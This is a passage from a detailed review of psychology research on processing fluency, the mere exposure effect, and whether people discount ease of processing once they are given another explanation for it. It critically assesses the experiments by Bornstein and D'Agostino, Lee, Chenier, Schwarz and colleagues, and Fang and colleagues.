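Almost all this work used neutral or mildly pleasant things, so Albrecht and Carbon's idea that ease amplifies existing reactions could also explain much of it. A line drawing of a horse, for example, is probably a little pleasant. If ease strengthened that reaction, people would like the drawing more even if ease were not pleasant in itself. As Albrecht and Carbon acknowledge, this explanation works less well for circles and patterns of squares, because there seems to be no existing reaction to amplify.

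The three accounts make different predictions about how ease will affect ratings of good, neutral and bad things:

| Account | Good item | Neutral item | Bad item |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ease is a neutral signal | Better or worse, depending on the question | Better or worse, depending on the question | Better or worse, depending on the question |
| Ease is pleasant | Better | Better | Less bad |
| Ease is an amplifier | Better | No change | Worse |

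Bad items are therefore a better test than good ones, because all three accounts allow ease to improve the ratings of good items when the question is how good they are. The row for the neutral signal describes the strongest version of that account, in which the question alone determines whether ease raises or lowers a rating. Albrecht and Carbon see their model as closer to a weaker version, in which people attribute the signal to the most obvious feature of a picture, such as how horrible it is.

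The first of their two experiments with photographs showed the amplifier's pattern. The second, in which the outlines stayed on screen for longer, showed only a small overall rise in ratings, which fits hedonic marking better.

In the second experiment, 28 of the 39 participants said they had seen the outlines. Albrecht and Carbon suggest this could explain the change, because participants may have realised why some pictures were easier to take in and discounted the ease. But nobody had told them what the outlines did, and an effect of less than a tenth of a point could easily appear in one experiment and not the other by chance.

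The best evidence on amplification comes from Landwehr and Eckmann (2020), in *The nature of processing fluency*. They ran two exploratory studies, then three confirmatory ones as a registered report, in which a journal reviews the study plan before the data are collected. This makes it harder to choose a theory after seeing which one the data support. All five studies indicated that ease both made judgments more positive and amplified them in whichever direction they already leaned.

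To see how the two effects would combine, suppose, as an invented example, that ease adds 0.1 points to every rating and also moves each rating 5% further from neutral. A rating 2 points above neutral would rise by 0.2, and a neutral rating would rise by 0.1. At 2 points below neutral the effects would cancel out, and at 3 points below, the rating would fall by 0.05. A researcher who tested only pleasant and mildly unpleasant things would conclude that ease never lowers ratings, while one who tested very unpleasant things might conclude that it does.

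The same combination appears in research on learned likes and dislikes. *Processing Fluency Effects in Evaluative Conditioning*, a conference abstract, describes experiments in which people came to like or dislike things that researchers had paired with something pleasant or unpleasant. The abstract reports that when colour contrast made the things easier to see, people rated them more positively overall, and the learned likes and dislikes also became stronger. In related studies, when people rated the same things repeatedly, the dislikes faded but the likes did not. A small pleasure from repetition would produce this pattern, because it would work against a dislike and support a liking. Most of these studies are unpublished.

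### What an explanation could remove

If ease is a neutral signal, a good explanation for it should remove its effect entirely. If ease is pleasant, an explanation may stop people from using the pleasure as evidence without removing the pleasure itself. People who know that a cake tastes good because of the sugar still enjoy it, though they may give the baker less credit.

How much readers discount the pleasure of easy reading depends on what they are asked. If the question is whether an article is accurate, they can attribute the pleasure to the print and set it aside. They have less reason to do this when asked how much they enjoyed the article, because the question is about their enjoyment, whatever caused it. Questions about liking or preference fall in between, since people may take them to be about the article or about their own experience of it.

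In a study that Reber and colleagues describe, Winkielman and Fazendeiro tested which of the two feelings people use. Participants saw pictures of common objects and animals, each preceded by a word. They liked a picture most when the word named it ("dog" before a dog), less when the word was only related ("key" before a lock), and least when the word was unrelated.

In a second version, the researchers played a slowed-down piece of new-age music. They told some participants that the music might influence how easily things came to mind, and others that it might influence how they felt about the pictures. Participants who could attribute the ease to the music still preferred pictures that followed a related word, but those who could attribute their feelings to it did not. Fang, Singh and Ahluwalia took up the same question in 2007.

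Reber and colleagues conclude that people base their liking on the pleasure that ease produces, not on the ease itself. If they are right, telling readers why a text is easy may not be enough, because readers would also have to realise that some of their good feeling about the text comes from the ease. But the first instruction may have failed for another reason. "How easily things come to mind" is a strange way to describe looking at a picture of a dog, and participants may not have connected it with anything they felt. The ratings also can't show whether the pleasure remained after people stopped basing their ratings on it. Testing that would require recording the smiling muscle while giving people an explanation.

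If hedonic marking is right, people are also less likely to escape the effect by expecting the ease. On the surprise account, expected ease has little influence. Reber and colleagues agree that ease has a particularly strong effect when it is surprising and people do not know its source. But Winkielman and colleagues argue that much of the pleasure does not depend on expectations. They compare it to exercise, where two push-ups feel easy and twenty feel hard, whatever a person expected.

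They also argue that ease can influence people who do not feel it. In one set of experiments, people thought faces they had seen repeatedly looked happier than new ones. Someone who thinks a face looks happy has no odd feeling to explain, and so has little reason to start discounting.

### Pleasure and interpretation together

The neutral and pleasant views have always partly agreed. In 2001, Winkielman and Cacioppo accepted that people draw further conclusions from ease and difficulty, but objected to the claim that ease is only a neutral experience. Schwarz and colleagues now combine the two views. In their account, easy processing produces a spontaneous pleasant reaction, and people also learn from it that what they are doing is easy. They interpret this information through lay theories, so it can support many different conclusions. They can also use the pleasure as information, but they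 don't have to, and Schwarz and colleagues reject the inference that ease must always improve an evaluation.

This explains why the evidence has been mixed. A little pleasure has no obvious use in judging how long a word stayed on the screen, but it seems directly relevant to judging a picture. In *Of fluency, beauty, and truth*, Schwarz (2018) similarly distinguishes judgments of beauty, where pleasure matters most, from judgments of truth, where conclusions drawn from ease matter most.

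Beliefs can also outweigh the pleasure. Winkielman and colleagues write that a reader may take ease as a sign that the author is a skilled writer or a simpleton. Shoppers sometimes value a product less when its advertisement is easy to read, perhaps because they associate ease with common things. Goals matter too, since people who want to be surprised or to own something unusual may prefer what is harder to process. A reader may also be disappointed by a book that turns out to be too easy.

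These additions make the view more realistic but also harder to test with ratings alone. If readers rate an easy text lower, they may have felt no pleasure, or felt it but judged the author unintelligent. The claim about the immediate reaction is easier to test because the smiling muscle responds before people give an opinion, but researchers still have to explain the results from students who were watching for negative reactions.

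## The view that recognising something makes people like it more

The neutral-signal view and the view that ease is pleasant both explain the mere exposure effect as a result of easier processing. Other psychologists think people like repeated things because they recognise them, or at least sense that they have met them before.

These theories differ on how recognising something as a repeat should affect liking. In Bornstein and D'Agostino's two-step model, recognition should reduce liking, because it gives people another explanation for the ease of processing. In the rival theories, it should leave liking unchanged or increase it. Stafford and Grimes (2012), in *Memory enhances the Mere Exposure Effect*, regard this as the crucial difference between theories of mere exposure. It is just as important for discounting, because if recognition increases liking, a reader who notices that a text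 is familiar may favour it even more instead of becoming wary of it.

### Why recognition might help

One rival theory is uncertainty reduction, which goes back to work by Berlyne and Stang in the 1970s. People are unsure what to make of something new. As they encounter it again, it becomes more familiar and their uncertainty falls, which feels good. After many encounters they get bored and like it less. Lee (1994), in *The Mere Exposure Effect*, reasoned that telling people about an earlier encounter should also reduce some of their uncertainty, even if they do not remember it.

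Chenier (2010), in *On the Cognitive Origins of Aesthetic Pleasure*, proposes that people choose their ratings more deliberately. In a typical exposure experiment, they have to say how much they like a series of shapes that are dull and hard to tell apart. They need some basis for their answers, and a few of the shapes feel familiar, so they rate those higher. Chenier adds that a small minority who noticed the repeated shapes and favoured them would be enough to produce the effect if everyone else rated the shapes at random.

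### Telling people what they have seen before

The most direct way to compare these theories is to change what people believe about their earlier encounters. Bornstein and D'Agostino did this in two experiments in 1994, which Chenier describes in detail. In the first, participants saw images too briefly to notice them, then rated a mixture of old and new images. Before the ratings, the researchers told one group that all the images were old, another that all were new, and a third neither. People who thought all the images were old gave lower ratings than the other two groups to both old and new images.

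Bornstein and D'Agostino thought these people rated all the images lower to correct for the effects of the earlier exposure, because they could not tell which ones they had seen. But the participants may also have been guessing what the researchers wanted. People who hear that they are about to see the same images again may assume they ought to find them boring. Bornstein and D'Agostino conceded that this could explain the result, and they relied more on their second experiment.

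This time the participants could see the images clearly during the exposure phase. The researchers gave the same three instructions as before. All three groups liked the new images about equally. People who were told that everything was old liked the old images least, those told nothing liked them more, and those told that everything was new liked them most. The group told that everything was old showed no preference for the old images.

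Guesswork is a less likely explanation for this result, since participants who thought they should be bored would presumably have rated the new images lower too. The two-step model also predicts the result. Only the old images had become easier to process, so only their ratings should fall when people have another explanation for the ease.

Lee published a very similar experiment in the same year, with a different result. Lee told one group that they had seen all the patterns before, and the other that they had seen none of them. As in Bornstein and D'Agostino's experiment, people who thought they had seen all the patterns had a weaker preference for the old ones. But they liked the old patterns as much as the other group did, and they liked the new patterns slightly more, although that difference was only marginally significant.

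Lee proposed that people who believed they had seen the new patterns found them vaguely familiar and so felt less uncertain about them. By the same reasoning, the instruction should also have made people like the old patterns more, but it did not. Lee suggested that the real exposures had already reduced uncertainty as far as possible. This may be true, but Lee offered this explanation after the fact.

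Chenier suspected that the instructions had caused the conflict, since they were false for many of the items and participants may have been reacting to a claim that did not match their memories. Chenier therefore tried to change people's beliefs without telling them anything. Forty students saw series of dot patterns, each made up of 15 distortions of one central pattern. After each series, they rated six patterns on a nine-point scale. Five of the six were old for half of the students, so that almost everything would feel familiar, and five were new for the other half. Every set of six included one old and one new central pattern, and Chenier compared the ratings of these two.

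The old central pattern scored 5.88 in both groups. The new one scored 5.59 when most patterns were old and 5.08 when most were new. The preference for the old pattern was therefore 0.29 points in the first group and 0.80 in the second. This matches Lee's result, in which the difference in liking for new patterns was also only marginally significant.

| Experiment | Why people might think everything was old | Liking for old items | Liking for new items |
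|---|---|---|---|
| Bornstein and D'Agostino's second experiment | The researchers told them so | Lower | About the same |
| Lee's 1994 experiment | The researcher told them so | About the same | Slightly higher |
| Chenier's experiment | Most of the items were old | The same | Slightly higher |

In all three experiments, old items lost some of their advantage when people had reason to think that everything was old. The results differ on whether liking for old items fell or liking for new items rose.

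The experiments were better at measuring the size of the advantage than at settling this disagreement. Each person rated both old and new items, so the researchers could measure the advantage within each person. To find out which rating had changed, they had to compare different people, who vary in how generously they use a scale. A rough calculation from the spread of Chenier's ratings shows that, with 20 students in each group, the real difference in liking for the old pattern could have been as large as 0.6 points in either direction. That is more than the half-point difference Chenier found for the new pattern.

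Chenier's experiment has two other weaknesses. Chenier inferred what the students believed from the mixture of patterns they saw, without measuring their beliefs directly. The students had also never seen the "old" central pattern itself, only distortions of it. People tend to like the most typical member of a familiar category even when they have never seen it, so the preference may have come partly from typicality rather than repetition.

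Chenier also argues that recognition can explain Bornstein and D'Agostino's second experiment. Some participants were told that all the images were old. Familiarity would not have helped them decide between the images, so they may have used something else, such as complexity. Participants who were told that all the images were new were also told that these would resemble the earlier ones. This may have prompted them to look for similarities and so rate the old images higher. The explanation is plausible, but Chenier did not test it directly.

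When someone chooses between an old item and a new one, it matters little which item's rating changed, because the choice depends on the gap between the two ratings. It matters more when people score each item separately. If Bornstein and D'Agostino are right, people will score an item lower when they realise they have seen it before. If Lee and Chenier are right, that realisation will not change the score, and unfamiliar items may score slightly higher when people mistakenly believe they are familiar.

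### Correcting facts but not feelings

Lee (2001) reported two more experiments in *The Mere Exposure Effect*. Lee first tested three things that might reduce uncertainty: having seen an item before, feeling that it was familiar, and being confident. Each made people's feelings about the items more positive.

The second experiment compared liking with cognitive judgments, which concern an item's properties rather than how it makes a person feel. When people had encountered items many times, they corrected their cognitive judgments but not their liking. Lee concluded that misattribution might explain how exposure affects cognitive judgments, but not how it affects liking.

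This would help explain why the evidence for misattribution is stronger for judgments such as how long a word stayed on the screen than for judgments of liking. But the two kinds of task were not matched. People can be wrong about how long a word lasted, so those who suspect a bias have a reason to correct for it. It is much less clear what it would mean to be wrong about liking a shape, so people may have seen nothing to correct, even if some of their liking came from misattributed ease. A fairer test would use factual and liking questions matched for difficulty, sensitivity to ease, and how likely they are to make people worry about being wrong.

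### Exposures too brief to notice

Bornstein and D'Agostino had another reason for thinking that awareness weakens the effect. In 1989 Bornstein reviewed about 200 studies of mere exposure and found larger effects in the nine that showed items too briefly for people to notice them. The effect was smaller when people saw items many times or for longer, or when they rated them soon afterwards. All these conditions make repeated items easier to recognise, which is when the two-step model predicts a smaller effect.

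Most of them also make an experiment more boring. Stafford and Grimes point out that Bornstein originally suggested boredom might explain the difference between brief and longer exposures. In 1990 Bornstein and others found no exposure effect among people prone to boredom. The review also compared experiments that differed in many other ways, so it could not show that awareness was responsible.

In *Stimulus Recognition and the Mere Exposure Effect*, Bornstein and D'Agostino (1992) showed participants polygons, abstract figures and photographs for either 5 or 500 milliseconds. In both experiments, repetition increased liking more after the 5-millisecond exposures than after the 500-millisecond ones.

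Newell and Shanks reported the opposite in 2007. De Zilva, Vu and colleagues (2013), in *Exposure Is Not Enough*, describe three experiments in which Newell and Shanks showed items for 40 or 400 milliseconds. Liking increased only for the items people had seen most often and for longest, which they also recognised best. Chenier suggests that the number of repetitions is one reason for the difference. Bornstein and D'Agostino showed some images up to 20 times, so people who could see them clearly may have decided the study was about boredom. Newell and Shanks showed theirs no more than nine times.

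A longer exposure also gives people more time to process an image and to get tired of it, so any difference from a brief exposure may not be due to awareness. De Zilva and colleagues avoided this problem with a technique called continuous flash suppression. They showed an image to one eye and a rapidly changing pattern to the other, which usually kept people from seeing the image. Each exposure could then last one second whether or not people were aware of the image. After each exposure, participants reported whether they had seen the image.

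In the first experiment, 1,005 students saw abstract outlines. Repetition slightly increased liking for the visible outlines but not for the hidden ones, though the difference between the two effects was not reliable. In the second experiment, 240 students saw faces. Repetition increased liking for the visible faces but not for the hidden ones, and the difference was reliable among the 65 students who had complete data for both.

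In the first experiment, 36% of the students said they had seen at least one image that should have been hidden, and in the second, 64% did. Most researchers check for awareness only with a memory test at the end, which would not have identified any of these students. Some of the effects that earlier researchers attributed to unnoticed exposures may therefore have come from participants who noticed them.

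These experiments do not refute the two-step model. Flash suppression may interrupt processing so early that a hidden face is no easier to process the next time. People would then have no extra ease to misattribute, so the model would also predict no effect. De Zilva and colleagues accept that nobody knows how far the brain processes such images. They also write that their results leave the claims about discounting largely unchallenged.

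Researchers have had trouble finding the effect even with ordinary methods. In *The cognitive-affective mechanisms of the mere exposure effect* (2022), Pestonji tested both noticeable and unnoticeable exposures and found no effect in the first three experiments. It appeared only in later experiments, which used procedures modeled on earlier studies with strong effects. If the effect depends this much on procedure, Bornstein and D'Agostino's single comparison from 1992 is not enough to show that awareness weakens it.

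Something may feel familiar to people even when they cannot recognise it. Chenier cites a 1986 study by Bonanno and Stillings, in which people saw shapes too briefly to notice them. Participants who were later asked which shapes they remembered could not tell old from new. Those asked which shapes felt familiar did better, and they picked the old shapes about as often as other people preferred them. So when people prefer shapes they cannot recognise, they may still be choosing what feels familiar.

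Chenier explains the evidence from people with amnesia in a similar way. In some studies they preferred things they had seen before, even though they could not recognise them, but in others they did not. They may have felt that the things were familiar but not trusted that feeling as a guide to memory, because they knew their memory was poor. A 2008 study by Willems, Salmon and Van der Linden supports this. People with amnesia recognised things as well as healthy people did when the researchers encouraged them to rely on their overall impression instead of details.

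### Liking what they recognise

Another way to compare the theories is to ask people whether they recognise each item and how much they like it. According to the two-step model, people should correct their liking downward when they recognise an item, so among old items they should prefer the ones they fail to recognise. Among new items, they should prefer the ones they correctly identify as new, because they will also correct their liking for items they wrongly think are old.

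Chenier reviewed experiments that asked both questions and mostly found the opposite. In all but one comparison, people preferred the old items they recognised. In 10 of 14 comparisons, they preferred the new items they wrongly thought they had seen, although only Wang and Chang reported a reliable difference.

Stafford and Grimes found the same pattern in a more natural setting. They put ten unfamiliar brand logos in the corner of the slides for an introductory psychology course. Over three lectures, each logo appeared nine times, for about two minutes in total, and the lecturers never mentioned them. Three days after the third lecture, 230 students saw each logo next to a new one. They chose the one they preferred and, in a separate set of pairs, the one they remembered.

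The students preferred the old logo about 60% of the time and picked it as the one they remembered 57% of the time. They were more likely to prefer an old logo if they recognised it, and more likely still if they were confident. Mistaken recognition had a similar effect. When students were sure they had seen a logo that was new, they preferred it 63% of the time. Exposure also increased liking separately from recognition, so recognition cannot be the whole explanation.

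In *Mere Exposure Effects on Implicit Stimulus Evaluation*, Van Dessel, Mertens and colleagues ran three online experiments with 3,623 people in total. Participants saw some invented words or unfamiliar brands more often than others. The researchers then measured participants' evaluations of these items indirectly, for example by how quickly they sorted each word together with good or bad words. The effect of exposure was more robust among people who accurately remembered how often they had seen each item.

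*Trait and state anxiety reduce the mere exposure effect* cites four other papers in which the effect did not shrink when people became more aware of the ease and could correct for it. Together, these findings are strong evidence against the idea that people automatically discount whatever they recognise. They are weaker evidence that recognition causes liking, because the researchers did not control which items each person would recognise. People may say they remember a logo because they like it. Stafford and Grimes allowed for how much other people liked each logo, but not for each student's own taste. The students who preferred new logos they were sure they had seen may have mistaken their liking for a memory.

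Recognition may also please people only when they are trying to remember. Grybinas, Kantner and Dobbins (2019), in *Mere exposure effect(s) in the context of explicit memory search*, report four experiments that combined memory questions with ratings of pleasantness. People gave higher ratings than usual to items they thought they recognised, and lower ratings to items they thought were new. When the task was to recall a word that went with the item, ratings likewise rose when people succeeded and fell when they failed.

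Grybinas and colleagues suggest that people enjoy finding what they are searching their memory for. If so, asking people about their memory may create much of the link between recognition and liking. A person who is not trying to remember anything would have no search to complete, and might get no extra pleasure from recognising something. This explanation works less well for the students who chose their preferred logos before anyone had asked them to remember anything.

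A student may also remember a logo from a lecture without thinking that this is why it is easy to process or why they like it. These studies are therefore evidence against the assumption that recognising something is enough to make people discount how easy it is to process. They cannot show what people would do if someone pointed out the connection.

### Explanations that do not need ease

Some researchers doubt that either ease or recognition is the main cause. A 2017 meta-analysis by Montoya and colleagues combined 268 curves from 81 articles, showing how liking and other judgments changed with repeated exposure. Liking typically rose and then fell for things people saw, but not for things they heard. Montoya and colleagues concluded that existing models did not adequately explain the findings. The decline fits the idea that people eventually get bored, which is already part of the uncertainty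 reduction theory, but boredom alone does not obviously explain why sounds differ.

Mrkva and Van Boven (2020), in *Salience Theory of Mere Exposure*, point out two other problems. Repetition has a larger effect when people see repeated items mixed with others than when they see one item on its own. It also increases liking more for neutral and pleasant things than for unpleasant ones. They argue that people like repeated things largely because those things stand out. On this account, how often people see something relative to everything around it matters more than how often they see it in total.

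Earlier experiments with Chinese characters suggest the same. People rated characters they had seen nine times on a scale from −3 to 3. The average rating was 0.77 when other characters in the series appeared three times, 0.20 when others appeared 81 times, and −0.02 when others appeared 243 times. These figures come from different experiments, so other differences between the experiments may explain why the ratings varied.

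Mrkva and Van Boven therefore varied both total and relative exposure in one experiment. When people had seen an item nine times, they liked it more if the other items had appeared less often than if the others had appeared more often. The total number of exposures had no significant effect. In another experiment, the researchers directly made items stand out, and people liked them more. These results are good evidence that salience can increase liking, but they do not rule out that ease also contributes, because things that stand out are sometimes easier to process. Mrkva and Van Boven note, however, that judgments of salience and ease are only weakly related.

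Zajonc offered a simpler explanation in *Mere Exposure* (2001), which treats the effect as a form of conditioning. When a person or an animal meets something repeatedly and nothing bad happens, they become more inclined to approach it than to avoid it. Zajonc argued that neither recognition nor ease of processing could explain the effect.

Paying attention to something may also increase liking more than just seeing it does. *Mental Rehearsal Increases Liking for Repeatedly Exposed Stimuli* (Kirby, 2014) describes six experiments on keeping things in mind. In the simplest, 85 students had to remember four letters and press a key whenever one of them appeared. Four other letters appeared just as often. The students later preferred the letters they had kept in mind, as measured by how quickly they paired letters with pleasant words. In a larger experiment, students showed the same preference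 when they pressed the key for the other letters instead, so pressing the key was not the cause. Another experiment produced similar results with abstract images.

Kirby presents this as a problem for the two-step model, in which people who remember earlier encounters well should be more likely to discount the ease. But keeping a letter in mind probably also makes it easier to process. The experiments therefore challenge the claim that remembering something reduces liking for it much more than they challenge the idea that ease increases liking.

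The finding that is hardest to explain by ease of processing comes from earlier studies that Van Dessel and colleagues ran and describe in their paper. They told people how often various items would appear but never showed them the items. The instructions alone changed people's automatic evaluations of the items. Since people had not seen any of the items repeatedly, repetition could not have made some easier to process than others.

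Van Dessel and colleagues suggest that people may infer that common things are good, perhaps because such things are usually harmless. They caution that real exposure may not work in the same way. If it does, knowing that something is common could make people like it more, even though the same knowledge is a reason to discount in the two-step model.

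## What happens when people are given another explanation for the ease

Telling people that they have seen an item before gives them a reason to discount the ease, but it may also make the item seem more familiar. To avoid this problem, most researchers who study discounting follow the logic of the weather study and attribute the ease to something unrelated to the item, such as background music. The claim about the music is usually false, which helps the experiment because the real cause of the ease is the same in every group and only people's beliefs about it differ.

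The theories lead to different predictions. If ease is a neutral signal, people should discount it once they attribute it to the music. If people judge by the pleasure that ease brings, they should discount that pleasure only when they attribute the pleasure itself to the music. People who think the music is getting in their way should give the ease more weight, since the task felt easy despite the music. If people like things because they recognise them, an explanation about music should make little difference, since it gives them no reason to doubt that they have seen the thing before. If people like things because the ease surprises them, the explanation should work best when they hear it in advance, because they will then expect the ease.

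Reber and Greifeneder (2017), in *Processing Fluency in Education*, treat successful tests of this kind as evidence that people draw inferences from ease. They add that ease could also make people think less carefully by suggesting that all is well.

Schwarz, Sanna and colleagues (2007), in *Metacognitive Experiences and the Intricacies of Setting People Straight*, predict that people who discount ease will instead base their judgment on the content of what they have read or remembered. For example, someone who easily thinks of two arguments for a plan may assume that there are many more. If they believe that music made the arguments come easily, they have only those two arguments on which to judge the plan.

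### Six examples or twelve

The best-known test is a set of three experiments on the ease of remembering, which Schwarz and five colleagues published in 1991. People described either six or twelve occasions when they had behaved assertively. Twelve occasions are better evidence of assertiveness than six, but they are harder to think of. In the second experiment, students who described twelve rated themselves as less assertive (4.7 on a nine-point scale) than students who described six (5.2). Students who described unassertive behaviour showed the opposite pattern, so people were apparently judging themselves by how hard it was to find examples.

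In the same experiment, the researchers tried to give students another explanation for the feeling by telling them how easy or difficult most other people had found the task. They expected students whose experience matched everyone else's to attribute it to the task and ignore it. The information had no significant effect. The researchers suggested afterwards that people who easily remember being unassertive may be bothered by it even if everyone else can do the same. Mentioning other people's difficulty may also have drawn more attention to the students' own.

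In the third experiment, 78 women at a West German university did the task while listening to meditation music through headphones. The researchers told some of them that the music helped people remember times when they had been assertive, and told others that it helped people remember times when they had felt insecure. A woman who easily thought of six assertive occasions could attribute that ease to the music only if she had been told that it helped people remember being assertive.

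When the music could not explain how easy or difficult the task felt, women rated themselves as more assertive after describing six occasions when they had been assertive (5.6) than after describing 12 (4.5). When the music could explain it, the order reversed, with ratings of 3.9 after six occasions and 4.8 after 12. The researchers concluded that women stopped relying on this feeling when they could attribute it to the music.

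There were only nine or ten women in each group, and the separate comparisons between 6 and 12 examples were mostly too uncertain to count as reliable. The women also did not find 12 examples significantly harder than six, so it is unclear how much difficulty they had to explain. Another problem becomes visible when the same averages are arranged by what the women believed about the music:

| What the women described | Music said to bring back assertive memories | Music said to bring back insecure memories |
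|---|---|---|
| 6 assertive occasions | 3.9 | 5.6 |
| 12 assertive occasions | 4.5 | 4.8 |
| 6 unassertive occasions | 3.1 | 5.1 |
| 12 unassertive occasions | 4.0 | 4.4 |

In every row, women rated themselves as less assertive when they thought the music favoured assertive memories. Discounting and augmenting the feeling of ease would produce this pattern, but so would giving the memories themselves less or more weight, which is a simpler explanation. A woman who believed that the music brought back assertive memories may have discounted those memories, however easily they came. If she remembered being unassertive in spite of the music, she may have taken those memories more seriously. The experiment therefore shows that beliefs about the music affected the women's judgments, but it is weaker evidence that the women discounted the feeling of ease.

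The basic effect is also in doubt. Replication Index's *Why Are Ease of Retrieval Effects so Hard to Replicate?* (2021) describes a project that repeated 12 experiments with a large, nationally representative sample. Only the assertiveness study failed to replicate. If ease of recall does not reliably affect how assertive people think they are, there is no reliable effect for an explanation about music to remove.

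### Rows of pale letters

In *The availability heuristic revisited* (1992), a working paper later published in a journal, Wänke, Schwarz and Bless used a question that was not about the participants. Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman had found in 1973 that people overestimate how many words begin with r and underestimate how many have r as their third letter. Words that begin with a given letter are easier to think of, so people may judge by that ease, or they may think of more such words and judge by the number.

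To rule out the second possibility, the researchers had everyone write down the same number of words, 10 with t as the third letter and then 10 beginning with t. Some students wrote the second list on paper printed with pale rows of the letter t. The researchers told some of these students that the letters would help them think of words and told the others that the letters would hinder them. A control group used blank paper. Everyone then estimated which kind of word was more common, on a scale from 1 (many more with t in third place) to 8 (many more beginning with t).

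Students who thought the paper had helped gave an average estimate of 3.8, compared with 5.4 in the control group and 6.1 among students who thought it had hindered them. Discounting and augmentation predict this order, but only the discounting was statistically reliable. With 28 students in total, the 0.7-point difference between the hindered and control groups could easily have arisen by chance. Wänke and colleagues suggest that students may have found it hard to believe the paper was hindering them when the task was so easy.

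This experiment separates ease from content better than the one on assertiveness, because everyone produced 10 words of each kind. Students rated the task as about equally difficult whatever they had heard about the paper. This fits the idea that an explanation changes how people use a feeling but not the feeling itself, although a moderate change could have gone unnoticed in such a small sample.

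The researchers gave the control group blank paper because students in earlier trials who saw the printed letters without an explanation sometimes made up their own theories about what the letters were for. People may therefore look for an explanation on their own if something about the situation is odd enough.

### Difficult fonts and bad handwriting

*Preference Fluency in Choice* (Novemsky and colleagues, 2007) applied the test to choices between products. In the first of four studies, people read product descriptions in a font that was either easy or difficult to read. In the others, they had to think of either a few or many reasons for their choice. People who found it difficult to form a preference were more likely to put off the decision or choose a compromise option, although the products were the same. These effects did not occur when the researchers led people to blame the difficulty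 on an unrelated cause.

This evidence is closer to reading than the memory experiments are, but it concerns decisions about products rather than opinions of the writing. It also concerns difficulty, which people may be more willing to discount than ease, just as participants in the weather study discounted bad moods but not good ones.

Research on handwriting comes closest to judgments of text quality. *On Writing Legibly* (Greifeneder and colleagues, 2010) reports three experiments in which people rated essays more highly when the handwriting was legible. The paper links this bias to how easily people could process the handwriting, and reports that evaluators could control for it. *Towards a better understanding of the legibility bias in performance assessments* (Greifeneder, Zelt and colleagues, 2012) describes the bias as systematic, so it repeatedly favours the same students, unlike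 a teacher's changing moods.

But people will try to control for handwriting only if they think it should not count. *The effect of variations in handwriting and print on evaluation* reports how 53 teachers graded compositions that impartial experts had all marked at 80%. The compositions differed in legibility, writing tools, and decorative features such as colour and underlining. Teachers let these features affect the grade when they considered them relevant and fair, and overlooked those they considered irrelevant. A teacher who believes neat work deserves credit would have no reason to change a grade after learning that neat work is easier to read.

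### Banner ads and meditation music

The most detailed test of discounting and liking comes from advertising research. In *An Examination of Different Explanations for the Mere Exposure Effect*, Fang, Singh and Ahluwalia (2007) had students read a five-page article about online education while banner ads rotated above the text. One ad was for Pretec, an unfamiliar brand of digital camera.

The first experiment exposed 219 students to the Pretec ad 0, 5 or 20 times. The researchers later showed each student the ad hidden in visual noise that gradually cleared. Students who had not seen the ad took 9.0 seconds to identify it, compared with 8.3 seconds after five exposures and 7.9 seconds after 20. Positive reactions to the ad rose from 3.91 to 4.73 and 5.11 on a nine-point scale, while negative reactions stayed about the same. Yet when students had to say which of two ads had appeared above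 the article, they did no better than chance.

In the second experiment, 304 students saw the ad either five times or not at all while listening to soft meditation music. Before the students rated the ad, the researchers told some that the music might make information easier to process, and asked them to ignore this sense of ease. They told others that the music might cause feelings, and asked them to ignore their feelings. They told a third group only that the music might influence their judgments, and asked them to ignore its effects. The rest received no instructions about the music.

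| What students heard about the music | Liking, ad not seen | Liking, ad seen five times | Reported ease, ad not seen | Reported ease, ad seen five times |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 4.75 | 5.92 | 3.22 | 3.98 |
| It might influence judgments | 4.76 | 5.77 | 2.63 | 4.11 |
| It might make processing easier | 4.81 | 4.72 | 3.10 | 2.82 |
| It might give rise to feelings | 4.83 | 4.74 | 4.00 | 3.62 |

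Five exposures raised liking by more than a point when students had no instructions, and by almost as much when they had only a general caution. The gain disappeared when students could attribute either the ease or their feelings to the music.

When students had not seen the ad before, all four groups gave it almost the same ratings, so the instructions did not simply make students harsher. Students probably did not lower their ratings to please the researchers either. They could not recognise the ad, so they had no way of knowing whether repetition had made it more appealing.

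Fang and colleagues argue that these results rule out a purely cognitive explanation, in which pleasure plays no part in the conclusions people draw from ease. They reason that if this explanation were right, only the story about ease should have removed the gain, and that if people judged directly by pleasure, only the story about feelings should have removed it. Since both stories did, they conclude that ease produces pleasure and that the pleasure affects how people interpret the ease.

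This conclusion is too strong, because the instruction about feelings was very broad. On the neutral-signal view, ease is a feeling, so a student who tried to ignore all feelings would have ignored the ease too. The neutral view can therefore explain why both stories worked. Students without instructions did report slightly better feelings after five exposures (4.46, compared with 3.77 after none), which suggests that some pleasure was involved. But they were asked how the ad made them feel just after rating how good and pleasant it was, so they may have been restating their liking.

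The results also conflict with Winkielman and Fazendeiro's earlier experiment, in which attributing the ease to music made no difference to how much people liked pictures. In both experiments, participants were told that music could make things come to mind more easily. Fang and colleagues also told students that it could make information easier to process, which makes more sense to someone who has just read an article. This may be why the explanation about ease had an effect only in the later study.

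A more serious objection is that the researchers told students to ignore the feeling, an instruction that may work even without an explanation for the ease. The results for the general caution partly answer this objection, since those students were also told to ignore something and their ratings hardly changed. But they were told to ignore the effects of the music, so a student who noticed none would have had nothing to correct, while students in the other two groups knew which feeling to set aside. To test whether the explanation mattered, the researchers would have needed to tell one group that music creates ease without asking them to ignore the feeling, and to tell another to ignore ease without mentioning music.

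The gain in reported ease for the repeated ad disappeared along with the gain in liking. This is a further problem, because students who felt the ease and then discounted it should still have reported that the repeated ad was easier to process. They may have subtracted what they thought was the music's contribution before answering, or the instructions may have changed how easy the ad felt. In the study with the printed letters, by contrast, the explanation had no reliable effect on how difficult people said the task was.

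The experiment is still better evidence than the memory studies. Each group had 36 to 40 students, and the comparison with the general caution is informative. But the overall test of whether the instructions changed the effect of repetition gave a p-value of .03, which is modest support for such a neat pattern.

If the result holds, it counts against Lee's conclusion that people correct factual judgments but not liking. Fang and colleagues offer a possible reason for the conflict. In Lee's experiment, people first counted the triangles in abstract patterns. Later, some judged which of two patterns had more triangles, and others judged which they liked more. The triangle question was similar to the earlier counting task, so people who answered it may have been more likely to recognise the patterns and suspect that repetition was affecting their judgment.

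### Explanations that come too late

Menon and Raghubir (2003), in *Ease-of-Retrieval as an Automatic Input in Judgments*, tested whether the timing of the explanation matters. They showed students an ad listing the features of a personal computer, then asked them without warning to recall either two features or eight. In the first study, those who recalled two features were more likely to say they would recommend the computer to a friend (4.33 on a seven-point scale) than those who recalled eight (3.27).

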